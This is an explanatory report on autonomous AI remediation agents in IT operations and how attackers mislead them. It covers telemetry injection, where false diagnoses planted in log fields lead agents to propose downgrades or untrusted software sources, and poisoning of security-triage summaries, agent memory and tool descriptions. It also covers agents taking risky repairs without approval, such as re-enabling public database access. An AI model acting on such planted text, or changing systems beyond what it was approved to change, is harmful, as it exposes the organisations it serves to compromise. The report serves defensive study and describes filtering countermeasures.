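# Security risks of fully autonomous remediation systems: misled agents, unauthorised repairs and access controls

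## How an autonomous remediation system works

An autonomous remediation system is an AI agent that monitors computer systems, diagnoses failures and repairs them without waiting for a person. The cloud providers Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) put such agents on general sale in the spring of 2026. Google uses its own internally. The three companies differ considerably in how much they let the agent do alone.

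The industry calls this field AIOps (AI for IT operations). An AIOps agent usually consists of a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) and a set of tools that let the model query systems and send them commands. A remediation is a change that ends a fault or contains an attack on a running system, such as a restart, a rollback to the previous version of a program, or a blocked network address.

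This design creates the security problem because the agent has permission to change systems a business depends on, and it chooses those changes based on data that outsiders can partly write.

### A web shop with a fault

A small web shop, for example, might have a web server that sends pages to customers' browsers and a database that holds the products and orders. The server answers each request using HTTP, the protocol of the web, and includes a numeric code in its reply, such as 200 for success, 404 for a page that does not exist, or 500 for a failure inside the server. The shop has one alert rule, which fires when there are more than 100 HTTP errors in 60 seconds.

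When an alert fires at night in a shop without an agent, it wakes the engineer on call. She checks whether the shop is down for everybody, looks up what her colleagues changed that day, and searches the records for the first error. *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's own practice by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, calls this stage a "scavenger hunt" across dashboards. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the name Google gave this work over two decades ago.) Then she makes a change, watches whether the errors stop, and writes down what happened.

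The records she searches are the shop's telemetry, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, divide into three kinds:

- logs, which are text records of single events, such as a failed checkout;
- metrics, which are measurements over time, such as processor load or requests per second;
- traces, which follow one request through every part of the system that handled it.

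The engineer then tries to find the root cause, the fault that causes the other symptoms. Suppose that the afternoon's new release opens connections to the database and never closes them, until the database refuses new ones and customers see error 500. Restarting the web server drops the stale connections and gets the shop working again for a few hours, but only rolling back the release fixes the fault. Both repairs clear the alert, so an engineer or agent that checks only the alert cannot tell the temporary repair from the lasting one.

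### The repair loop

An AIOps agent takes over this work in four steps: activation, analysis, choice of a repair, and execution.

An outside trigger starts the agent. In the shop, the trigger is the alert rule; elsewhere it can be an anomaly detector, a support ticket, a message in a chat channel or a timetable. An AWS author quoted by InfoQ (2026) says the AWS agent begins "immediately without human prompting" when a connected alarm or ticket arrives. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how an alarm about a firewall fault reaches the agent. The alarm sends a notification, and a small program fetches a secret key and uses it to sign the message, which then goes to the agent's web address. The signature shows that the alarm came from the company's own monitoring, but not who caused the errors behind it.

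In the analysis step, the agent queries telemetry over several rounds, using each result to choose the next query. For the firewall fault, the AWS agent reads the firewall's logs and rules, network traffic records, routing tables and recent account changes. Some agents also read program code. In *The Agent that investigates itself*, a post on a Microsoft blog, sanchitmehta (2026) describes an alert about the agent's own running costs, which showed that the model was reusing less and less of its stored text. The agent split the work between parallel copies of itself. One found that part of the alarm was false, because some requests were too short for storage to apply (about 180 tokens, or word fragments, against a minimum of 4,096). The other traced a real fall in reuse, from about 70% to 48% in a week, to a single code change. The agent then submitted a correction for each problem.

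In the third step, the agent decides on a cause and a repair, which in the shop would be the release and a rollback. AWS's agent writes its choice out as a plan. According to AWS, the plan includes actions to end the incident, check that the repair worked, and undo it if necessary.

Our shop's agent executes a repair by running commands in a shell, the text interface through which an administrator gives a computer instructions, so it can do whatever the shell's account is allowed to do. After the repair, the agent checks the alert again. Google's agent, AI Operator, waits for a set period after each repair. If the alert has not cleared, it investigates again and tries something else.

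Pasquini and colleagues distinguish two ways of running the loop. With a human in the loop, the agent analyses the problem and recommends a repair, which an engineer carries out. In fully autonomous mode, the agent also carries out the repair, and no person approves it. Products also offer a middle form, in which the agent carries out the repair after someone clicks to approve it.

saziz_msft (2025), in *Fix It Before They Feel It*, published a timed demonstration of fully autonomous mode on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The presenters put a deliberately slow version of a web application into service, and response times rose from about 50 to about 1,500 milliseconds. Some four minutes later the alert fired. Four seconds after that the agent had compared the response time with its stored baseline and swapped the old version back in, and within another half-minute the application was healthy. The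 agent then posted a message to the team and opened a ticket for the developers. Nearly all the delay lay in the alert.

### What changes when a model picks the repair

Operations teams automated repairs long before language models existed. A script might restart the web server whenever memory runs low and do nothing else. Anyone can read the script beforehand to see the worst it can do.

The Azure demonstration works much like a script. Its designers told the agent to roll back if the application had slowed by more than 20%, a rule that a few lines of ordinary code could have applied. The code might also have calculated the slowdown more reliably. One sample result in the post gives a slowdown of 332%, but the response times beside it (116 and 212 milliseconds) work out at 83%. Both figures exceed 20%, so the rollback still followed the rule.

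Makers promote these agents as able to handle faults for which nobody wrote a rule. Microsoft says its agent, unlike a script, may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, depending on the evidence. To make that possible, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. sanchitmehta goes further and argues that ready-made queries and narrow tools had limited the agent, and that it did better with a full shell inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can install software as it works.

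Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, gives a sound engineering reason for this, based on Ashby's law. Under this principle of control theory, the more states of a system a controller has to handle, the more complex the controller must be. The drawback is that nobody can list the agent's possible actions in advance, as they could by reading a script. The web shop's agent can do anything its account has permission to do, in any order.

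### Four places where the loop can fail

The first weak point in the shop is the agent's input. The web server's log records parts of each request, such as the address a visitor asked for, so any visitor can put words into it. An outsider can use this for prompt injection, placing text in a model's input to make it pursue the outsider's aim. Prompt injection through telemetry, by way of ordinary public requests, is called telemetry injection. Anyone can also start the agent, since 101 requests for nonexistent pages will trigger the alert. Input can also fail without an attack, for instance when a logging service stops and leaves a gap in the records.

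An agent with accurate data can still make a bad judgement. It may blame the database for a fault in the release, or choose a repair that ends the fault but does harm elsewhere. One of Microsoft's worked examples comes close to this kind of failure. A web application had lost its connection to its database because somebody had disabled public access to the database server. The agent diagnosed this correctly and, after a person clicked to approve, restored the connection by re-enabling public access and adding a firewall rule. The health check passed, but it could not show whether public access should have been restored, since somebody may have disabled it on purpose.

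The agent also has authority, meaning the permissions of the account it uses. The shop's agent needs to restart a web server and roll back a release. If its account can also delete the database or read customers' addresses, a mistake or an attack at either of the earlier points can cause the agent to do those things too.

The last step is execution. A sensible decision can still produce a command that runs on the wrong server, runs twice, or runs at a bad time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of removing a group of servers from the rotation that shares out user traffic, which is low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk during a regional peak. They add that an AI agent's speed and scale let its failures spread further and faster than a human operator's.

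### The systems in use in 2026

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's product for customers of its cloud. It can act on virtual machines, storage, networks and databases. Microsoft lists incidents and schedules as the agent's main triggers. Two separate settings control what the agent may do.

An autonomous remediation agent's permission level limits what it can do. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent at Reader level can view resources and telemetry, while an agent at Privileged level can also change the types of resource it finds in its area. If the agent lacks a permission, it asks to use an administrator's permissions for that operation only.

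The second is its run mode. In Review mode the agent proposes an infrastructure change and waits for someone to approve or deny it, and in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards. According to Microsoft's documentation, a new agent's general default is Review, but each incident response plan and scheduled task is set to Autonomous unless the customer chooses otherwise. Microsoft also recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, so a customer who accepts the default on a response plan for a live service gets Autonomous mode where Microsoft recommends Review. Review mode holds back only Azure infrastructure operations, so the agent can still send emails, post to chat and query outside data sources without approval.

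Microsoft engineers who rebuilt the product describe stricter controls in production, where the agent can read freely, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. This conflicts with the documented default for response plans. The engineers may be describing Microsoft's own installations, or a different version from the one documented. An organisation that relies on either description would be wise to test whether it holds for its own agent.

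AWS DevOps Agent stops earlier in the loop. AWS says that it automatically investigates each incident, determines a root cause and proposes a mitigation plan. AWS markets it as an autonomous on-call engineer, but only its activation and analysis are autonomous. A person reviews the plan or passes it to another agent, using instructions that AWS supplies in a form the agent can carry out. Whoever runs that second agent then decides how changes are approved. At its re:Invent 2026 conference, AWS introduced a successor, AWS Ops Agent. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that an AWS vice president said it can help investigate and resolve issues, but that statement does not establish whether it makes changes unaided.

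Google grades its agents by autonomy, from L0, where people do everything except perhaps monitoring, to L4, where the agent manages an entire incident and adapts its approach. AI Operator runs at L2 for critical operations, where a human engineer must accept the repair, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it carries out the repair alone. A separate control system sits between the agent and the machines, and can send an L3 request back to a person if acting at that moment looks risky.

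| System and setting | Repairs it makes unaided | Repairs that wait for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent, response plan or scheduled task at its default | Any that its permissions allow | Those for which it lacks permission |
| Azure SRE Agent, Review mode | None on Azure infrastructure | All changes to Azure infrastructure |
| AWS DevOps Agent | None; it delivers a plan | All |
| Google's AI Operator | Those for minor incidents | Those for critical operations |

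Remediation agents are gaining access to more systems as they become more autonomous. At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft gave Azure SRE Agent its own identity in the company directory and, in preview, connections to AWS and Google Cloud, according to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog pages. The Google Cloud connection starts with read access only. Microsoft also released a more limited agent, which debugs one of its services and can only read and propose fixes.

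### How well agents repair faults

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey 185 records on agents for networks and IT operations, and note that the field lacks a stable set of evaluation tasks. They find that the evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read telemetry and diagnose problems, but much less complete for agents that change configurations or run the whole loop. To make comparisons fair, they describe each level of autonomy as A = (T_read, T_write, G): the tools the agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks and approvals. An agent whose T_write is empty cannot make changes, so its success rate is weak evidence of how an agent that can restart servers would perform.

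The largest figures for repair itself come from the companies that make these systems. In March 2026, Microsoft reported that more than 1,300 agents were working on its own services and had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents. Elsewhere it describes 35,000 incidents as "handled autonomously" over nine months, a looser term than "mitigated". By August, the agents had processed 1.5 million incidents across more than 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without a person, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026). The 50% is a maximum, not an average, and the announcement does not define "resolved", so the figure might include alerts that cleared by themselves while the agent was still investigating.

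sanchitmehta is more candid about what lies behind such rates. For many internal teams the agent could investigate and mitigate roughly half of incidents, but the good scores clustered where engineers had prepared the ground with response plans for particular faults, purpose-built helper agents and ready-made queries. On unfamiliar incidents it did much worse. After the team gave the agent source code and a file system to work in, its score on novel incidents rose from 45% to 75%. The score records whether the investigation addressed the actual root cause, in the judgement of the engineer on call, so it measures diagnosis and not repair. Even so it matters for fully autonomous mode: in a quarter of the novel cases an agent with permission to act would have had the wrong cause, or none, to act on.

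Google's best-supported figure is smaller and comes from a controlled comparison of incidents with and without an AI-written hypothesis about the cause. The hypothesis cut the mean time to mitigate by 10%. Using dashboards that an AI system assembles for each incident was associated with a reduction of about 44%. People made the repairs in both cases. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and Google grades it strictly, giving no credit for "roll back" unless the agent also names the exact program and version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish no success rate for it, but they show one run in which it got the cause wrong and failed to end the incident.

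### The case for letting agents act alone

Advocates first point out that agents can respond to incidents at night. Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026) reports that AWS advertises an agent that starts work the moment an alert comes in, "whether at 2 AM or during peak hours", and that an AWS vice president claims incidents are resolved three to five times faster. Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on the idea and whose essay Hochstein discusses, wants agents to be the first responders everywhere, fixing what they can and calling a person only for something "genuinely novel, with the evidence already assembled".

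A second argument is that the workload will grow. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI coding tools to multiply the amount of new software by as much as four, with a matching increase in work for the people who keep it running. The Microsoft engineers add that requiring approval for every action defeats the purpose, because a person still operates the system "one click at a time". They keep human review for irreversible, high-consequence actions and want to make a much larger set of other actions safe enough to run unattended.

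How much time full autonomy saves over approval depends on how quickly an engineer can respond. In the Azure demonstration, approval from an engineer already at her desk would have added perhaps a minute to an outage of about five minutes. At two in the morning, waiting for approval could add half an hour, which is a real argument for full autonomy at a shop that loses orders during an outage. The argument is strongest for repairs that are easy to undo, such as a rollback to a version that worked yesterday.

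Hochstein accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, but he objects to the assumption that an agent will hand over when it can't resolve one. He expects an incident in which the agent tries a repair, makes things worse and tries again, so that the people who finally step in face the original fault, the damage from the repairs and an agent that is still issuing commands. AI Operator escalates when it cannot identify a root cause or when a case falls outside its limits. That rule does not help when the agent has found a wrong answer and rates it as correct, which is also the state an attacker would want to produce.

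## How attackers mislead the agent through the data it reads

The web shop's log records the addresses that visitors request, so an attacker can use a request to plant a false diagnosis where the agent will read it, along with a repair that makes the shop easier to break into.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this attack on isolated copies of three applications and published the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. In about nine out of ten trials, the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. The models they used are now old, so how the attack works matters more than the exact rate.

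### What an outsider needs

The attacker in this study has no password and no access to the company's network. The attack requires the company to run an AIOps agent, offer the public a website or similar interface, and keep at least one kind of record that includes something a visitor sent. The attacker does not need to know which model the agent uses, what instructions it has, which parts of a request the company records, or whether a person approves repairs.

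The attacker cannot edit the log either. In the usual form of prompt injection, an outsider writes a whole web page or email for a model to read. Here the web shop writes its own telemetry, so an outsider can only send requests to the site and hope that the shop records the part containing the attacker's text.

Causing errors makes this much more likely. Suppose 300 logins fail in an hour. If the log records the usernames as well as the failures, an engineer can tell whether one customer has forgotten a password or somebody is guessing accounts. Well-designed applications therefore record the input behind an error, such as the username, the address requested, or the browser name. The visitor's computer sends all of these as text, and the visitor can make it send any text.

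In log injection, an older attack, an intruder typically uses control characters or similar tricks to forge log entries or cut them short. Strict rules about the log's format protect against that, but not against telemetry injection, where the entry is correctly formatted and accurately records a visitor's request for a page with a very strange name.

Researchers had misled automated defenders before, but they gave the attacker much more power. Pasquini and colleagues point to two earlier studies of network-defence agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Molina-Markham and colleagues showed in 2021 that tampering with telemetry could corrupt such agents' decisions. In 2025 Burbano and colleagues studied an attacker who steers them with false signals. In both studies, the attacker has already broken into part of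 the system, and in the later one can also create or alter logs and alerts at will. The web shop's attacker does not need to break in first, because the shop itself writes the misleading record in response to a public request.

### From a public request to the agent's input

The planted text has no effect until the agent reads it. The requests that carry the text also cause errors, and the trials used the same alert rule as the web shop, so enough of these requests in one minute will start the agent. The attacker therefore uses the same requests to cause the incident and to supply an explanation for it.

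An agent that inspects the system on a schedule does not need an alert to start investigating, so the attacker can leave a visible run of errors in the telemetry and wait for the next inspection.

Pasquini and colleagues describe one run in detail. The target was a small social network, and the agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the alert, the agent listed the available metrics and checked network errors, lost packets and memory use. In its fifth action, it fetched the web server's log. One entry recorded an attempt to follow a nonexistent user, and the username was a sentence explaining the errors and recommending a repair. An engineer would probably have found such a username suspicious. The agent read the traces, then submitted the planted cause and repair as its own findings.

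### Why a false diagnosis works better than a command

The obvious approach for an attacker is to plant text that orders the agent to do something. Pasquini and colleagues collected ten standard injection texts from public sources, such as demands that the model ignore its instructions or play a character without rules, and combined each with a harmful repair. They tested these on the application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, with the model's external safeguards switched off.

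None of the ten texts worked. In 53.6% of runs the agent identified the entries as malicious and proposed countermeasures, such as limiting how many requests one address may send. In 42.9% it ignored the text, and in the remaining 3.6% it ran out of steps. (Three runs for each text should make 30, but these percentages fit 28.)

The texts that did work describe a cause for the errors and a repair that seems to follow from it, without giving the model orders. In the web shop, the attacker might blame the 404 errors on a conflict between the new web server and the database, and suggest going back to an older version of the server. Once the agent installs that version, the attacker can exploit a published security flaw in it.

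Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing what its designers wanted, usually because they left a gap in the task. In the adversarial form, an attacker plants the shortcut. The agent is looking for a cause and a repair, and the attacker has written both into the log. A similar trick, using pop-up windows instead of log entries, had already worked on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen.

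The planted cause should also fit the alert, since an explanation for failed logins would look odd beside a flood of 404 errors. The attacker can match the two because they choose which errors to produce. Facts visible from outside, such as the shop's web server software, make the text more convincing.

In the extended version of their paper, Pasquini and colleagues explain why the two kinds of text have such different results. A command tries to replace the agent's task, which developers train their models to resist. A false diagnosis changes the evidence the agent uses for its existing task. They add that developers train injection detectors mainly on ordinary prose, which may be why the three detectors they tried caught few or none of these texts.

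The agent often made the false diagnosis more believable by adding details to it. In the social network run, it looked up the web server's exact edition and version, which were not in the planted text or visible to the public, and put them in its report. In another run, it wrote that the errors had begun after a recent restart of the web server. The researchers had reinstalled the application before every run, so the server may well have restarted, but the attack caused the errors.

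A person who approves repairs can miss this error, because the version number is correct when they check it. A second model reviewing the first one's work can miss it for the same reason. To find the error, the reviewer has to ask what evidence connects the version to the 404 errors and trace that evidence to a sentence in a username field.

### What the trials measured

Pasquini and colleagues ran the trials on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that provides working applications and agents to maintain them. They used its three applications (the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site), two models (GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1) and two agent designs. The simpler design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and action. Flash also supervises its own workflow and can take account of past failures.

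In each trial the attacker wanted one of three harmful repairs:

- adding an untrusted source of software, through which the attacker could install any program;
- downgrading a service to a version with a known security flaw;
- weakening a setting, for example by moving health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections.

These choices make 36 combinations. The researchers ran each one five times on freshly installed machines, for 180 trials. An agent could take at most 35 steps, and a run without an answer counted as a failure for the attacker. Another model, o4-mini, compared the agent's answer with the repair the attacker wanted. The researchers checked about 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

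The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average. The extended version lists every combination, and grouped by agent and application the successes are:

| Agent and model | Social network | Online shop | Hotel site |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| ReAct, GPT-4.1 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Flash, GPT-4o | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Flash, GPT-4.1 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

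This adds up to 162 successes, or 90%. The failure analysis in the conference version lists 20 failed runs, which leaves 160 successes, or 89%. The two versions differ only on the hotel site, which has 11 failures in one and 13 in the other, and this does not materially change the result.

Flash with GPT-4.1 was the strongest agent, but it still adopted the attacker's repair in 37 of 45 trials (82.2%). Six of its eight successful defences were on the hotel site, where the only telemetry an outsider could influence was traces that recorded web addresses. Web addresses cannot contain spaces or many other characters, so the software replaces those characters with codes, and the planted text reached the agent badly garbled. On the other two applications, the agent adopted the attacker's repair in 28 of 30 trials.

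In nine of the 20 failed attacks, the planted text never reached the agent. This was the attacker's main problem in the online shop, where every 100 requests produced only about 5.5 tainted records and the agent had a lot of genuine telemetry to read instead. In another seven failures, the agent read the text but ignored it or gave it little weight. The agent recognised an attack in only the remaining four. That is four of 180 trials, whereas with the ten standard injection texts it had recognised an attack in more than half.

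Changing the trigger made little difference. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the 404 alert with one for failed logins, the attack on the strongest agent succeeded in all ten runs. When that agent inspected the applications on a schedule, without any alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

The 90% figure is the share of trials in which an agent submitted the harmful repair as its answer. In fully autonomous mode, that agent or a second one would then carry out the repair if its account had permission. Straiker, a company that sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated the remaining steps of such an attack on its own test shop. In *Escape from Pod 9*, Arrucha (2026) reports that a false health alert inside one failed login led an agent to install software that took over the machine and encrypted the shop's files. The vendor's demonstration used a deliberately permissive system,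 in which the agent could create any workload without approval, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it would.

Two features of the trials probably raised the success rate. The researchers assumed that the defender did not know about the attack. They also ran the applications without any real fault, so there was no true cause for the agent to find instead of the planted one. During a real outage, the agent would also find evidence of the actual cause.

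How much that evidence would help depends on how well the agent can diagnose faults. Pasquini and colleagues also ran the strongest agent on 12 benchmark tasks with real faults and no attacker. It succeeded in half of its 36 runs, but in none of the nine that asked it to analyse the cause. An agent that rarely finds the cause itself has little basis for rejecting a false one suggested by an attacker.

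### Making an intrusion look harmless

Sometimes an attacker wants the agent to do nothing. An agent that judges an attack harmless will not block the address it comes from. Pasquini and colleagues mention this aim, but their trials concern harmful repairs.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this kind of attack on assistants that security teams use for triage, the sorting of alerts by how serious they are. The records these assistants read are even less trustworthy than ordinary telemetry, because they describe attacks and so consist largely of what attackers sent. A single request can contain both an attempted break-in and a note that presents it as harmless.

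For each test they generated 200 artificial log records, of which 120 were malicious, and added a planted text to one field of every malicious record. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, then did one of three jobs: it labelled the record, summarised it, or recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence, which makes 48 tests in all. With no defence in place, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

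| Planted text | Label: attack judged harmless | Summary: attack hidden or played down | Advice: no action against the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the log's end, with a verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Command disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plain commands also worked poorly here. The false claim of authority, written as a note from the security team, worked best on labels. Pandey and Bhujang think the model still detects the signs of the attack but gives them less weight when somebody senior appears to have cleared the record.

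Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. The planted text imitated the marker that closes a log entry and followed it with a verdict of "benign", as though an analyst had already finished the work. The model seldom repeated that verdict, but instead left out the attack, softened the description or concluded that nobody needed to act. In one case it described a textbook attempt to attack a database as routine traffic. A monitor that checks only for "benign" labels would miss nearly all of these summaries.

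The task in the advice column is closest to what an AIOps agent does. The rates are lower there, but the model still recommended no action in 34% and 39% of cases. This delays the response when a person reads the advice, and in fully autonomous mode there might be no response at all.

Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error for the main figures at 7 to 9 percentage points. Their strictest defence lowered the average success rate over all jobs and texts from 26.6% to 11.8%. They tested one small model on artificial logs, and it could not query other systems or take any action. They expect agents that can do these things to be more exposed. Such an agent might also check a second source and discover the deception, so their expectation needs to be tested.

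### Newer models and repeated attempts

All three models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, so neither study gives a success rate for the agents that companies can buy now.

Newer models may be harder to mislead, but the evidence comes from only two models, too few to establish a trend. The attack by Pasquini and colleagues succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. They attribute the difference to GPT-4.1 more often identifying the planted entries as broken and out of place in a log. However, seven of the ten additional failed attacks on GPT-4.1 came from the hotel site, where the text was garbled. On the other two applications, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 92%.

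Older results can also overstate the risk. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier published findings about prompt injection. It predicted that commands to ignore instructions would get 92% of malicious records labelled harmless, but none of these commands worked on the real model. Attackers also adapt, so text written for GPT-4o is a poor test of how a newer model would handle attacks written for it.

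Suppose that a current agent accepts a planted diagnosis in only 5% of attempts. That may still be too often, because the attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, then the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the figure is 18% for 20 attempts and 63% for 100. Each attempt takes about a hundred web requests.

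A small experiment can easily miss a rate of this size. The ten standard injection texts failed in every run, but 28 consecutive failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

Assuming independence overstates the chances of an attacker who keeps sending the same text. An agent that rejects a text because it recognises the wording will probably reject it again, and if the shop's software garbles the text, it will do so every time. In the extreme case, the attack always works in one shop in 20 and never works in the other 19. The average success rate is still 5%, but 20 attempts succeed in only 5% of shops, the same as one attempt. Real shops probably fall between this case and full independence, and any such differences between them bring the average chance of success in 20 attempts below 64%.

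A more careful attacker can vary the wording, the supposed cause or the repair between attempts. Because the attempts are less alike and the attacker may learn from each failure, the chance of success can rise above what the formula gives using the first attempt's success rate. Pandey and Bhujang did not study attackers who adjust their texts this way.

Each attempt also gives the shop a chance to detect the attack, because it leaves records and may set off an alert. An agent or engineer who recognises just one attempt can block the source and warn others. A shop that investigates after the second attempt faces a much smaller risk than one that lets 20 go unnoticed, even if both use the same model. An organisation testing its agent should therefore measure how many attempts go unnoticed as well as how many succeed.

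### Tickets, documents and tools

AIOps agents read other texts besides logs, and a support ticket would be more useful to an attacker. It goes directly to the agent, has room for a full explanation, and can start an investigation without a flood of errors. Pasquini and colleagues say that tickets give the attacker the most control over the timing and content of the alert, provided that outsiders can submit them. In the web shop, outsiders could do this only if messages from the customer contact form become tickets for the agent. A company chat channel is harder to reach, since the attacker would need an employee's account or an automated service that copies customers' words into the channel.

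Many agents also search stored documents for background. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product review with hidden text claiming that the user has authorised a payment. An AIOps agent is more likely to search runbooks, which are a company's written instructions for known faults.

An attacker normally needs an employee's access to change a runbook, which rules out most outsiders. But the agent has more difficulty recognising malicious instructions in a runbook than in a log entry. Instructions in a log's username field are a warning sign, whereas a runbook is supposed to contain instructions, so a harmful step looks like all the others.

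Attackers can also plant text in the replies that an agent gets from its tools. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent searches a mailbox and finds an email claiming that the previous search failed and asking for a project folder to be deleted to clear the cache. As in adversarial reward-hacking, the attacker invents a fault and then proposes a harmful repair. Zhang and colleagues add that models are more likely to follow text near the end of their input, so an application that appends each tool's reply there makes the model more likely to follow a planted instruction. Their examples illustrate an argument for better monitoring and do not show how often such attacks succeed.

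Before an agent can use a tool, its model has to read a description of what the tool does. Applications often fetch these descriptions from separate programs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Whoever controls such a program can write text that the model reads before any incident begins. Pasquini and colleagues warn that AIOpsShield, the filter they propose for cleaning telemetry, cannot protect an agent against a malicious tool.

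### When the agent remembers a false diagnosis

Some agents keep notes from one incident to use in the next, so text that an attacker gets into those notes can affect the agent's later work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In one, a web agent read a single manipulated product page, saved the instructions it found there, and later recalled them on other websites, where they bypassed its permission checks. In another, an attacker with access to a shared memory planted entries that took effect only when a user's request contained a certain phrase. Because the agent otherwise worked normally, ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem.

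An agent can also lose track of how far it should trust a note. To save space, memory systems merge older notes into shorter ones. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. In the web shop, a note that an unknown visitor had blamed the server version for 404 errors might become a note that the server version causes them. When the researchers stored each note with a label recording its authority, the resulting unauthorised actions stopped.

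The check after a repair may make matters worse. The web shop's agent checks whether the alert has cleared, but in this attack the alert depends on errors that the attacker produces. If the attacker stops sending requests once the agent has downgraded the server, the alert clears and the downgrade appears to have worked. An agent that saves its successful repairs would then save the false diagnosis as proven, and might apply it months later to a real fault. The trials by Pasquini and colleagues ended when the agent submitted its answer, so they do not show how often this would happen. Shah and Kathrotia describe the same weakness in coding agents, where a test can confirm that stored code works but not that it came from a trusted source.

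## Cleaning and screening what the agent reads

A defender can deal with planted text before the agent reads it by removing everything outsiders wrote, which requires knowing where outsiders can write. Alternatively, the defender can keep outsiders' text and block only what a detector judges hostile, which requires being able to tell hostile text from harmless text.

Removing outsiders' text from the telemetry has worked much better against false diagnoses than trying to detect planted text. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, removal stopped all of their attacks, while the best of three detectors caught 15% of the planted texts. The attacker did not adapt to the defence in either test.

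### Removing outsiders' text

AIOpsShield, the filter that Pasquini and colleagues built, sits between the telemetry and the agent. It relies on three features of operations work. An application writes a limited set of record types, which its owner can list in advance. Most records have a fixed layout, so software can separate their parts. An engineer can usually find a fault without knowing exactly what a visitor typed. A general-purpose assistant could not use such a filter, because its user wants it to read the words on a web page.

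The web shop would set up the filter before putting the agent into service:

1. A crawler goes through the site and lists the addresses and forms that accept input. Engineers add any that it missed.
2. A second program sends faulty requests to all of them, with a marker string (a word that occurs nowhere else) in each field that a visitor could fill in.
3. The filter collects the shop's logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including versions with different capitals or in an encoded form. Outsiders can write wherever the marker turns up.
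4. For each kind of record that contains the marker, the filter obtains a template, which recognises such records and splits them into named parts. It labels the part that held the marker as untrusted.

For a failed login, the marked record might look like this:

`14:02:10 login failed: user "MARKER" is not registered, client 203.0.113.7`

The time, the username and the client's address vary from one record to the next, but only the username is untrusted.

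A language model writes the templates for loosely formatted records such as this one. Ordinary code then tests each template on five versions of the record, with random strings of printable characters in place of the marker, so that an attacker cannot evade the template with an unusual symbol. If the template fails, the model gets an error message and tries again. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the result. The records used for set-up contain no text from outsiders, so an attacker cannot use them to mislead the model that writes the templates.

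Suppose an attacker now tries to log in with a false diagnosis as the username. The shop's log records:

`14:17:29 login failed: user "(a sentence blaming the new server version and recommending the old one)" is not registered, client 203.0.113.7`

The agent receives:

`14:17:29 login failed: user User#12 is not registered, client 203.0.113.7`

A given username gets the same label, such as User#12, in every record and every later investigation. The agent can still tell 300 failed logins to one account from single failures on 300 accounts. The original log is unchanged, and engineers can read it.

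Set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks with the filter in place. None succeeded, because the filter replaced every planted text before the agent could read it.

### What the agent loses

The filter hides information, so it could make the agent worse at its job. To measure this, Pasquini and colleagues repeated their 36 runs of the 12 benchmark tasks with the filter in place. The agent succeeded in 17 runs, compared with 18 without the filter. In the nine runs where the task was a repair, it succeeded four times both with and without the filter.

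The difference is statistically insignificant, as reported, but the test was unlikely to reveal a drop in the agent's score. Without the filter, the agent already failed five of the 12 tasks every time, so the filter could not lower its score on those. Each of the 12 tasks also involves either a wrongly set network port or a missing database user, and neither fault depends on what a visitor typed.

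Some faults depend on the values that the filter hides. Suppose the shop's checkout crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. The agent would see failures for User#12, User#31 and dozens of others, with nothing to connect them. An engineer could find the apostrophe in the original log, but in fully autonomous mode nobody would look there unless the agent gave up and called someone. The filter could preserve some of this information by recording the length of each hidden value and the kinds of character in it, for example. Pasquini and colleagues did not test such a version.

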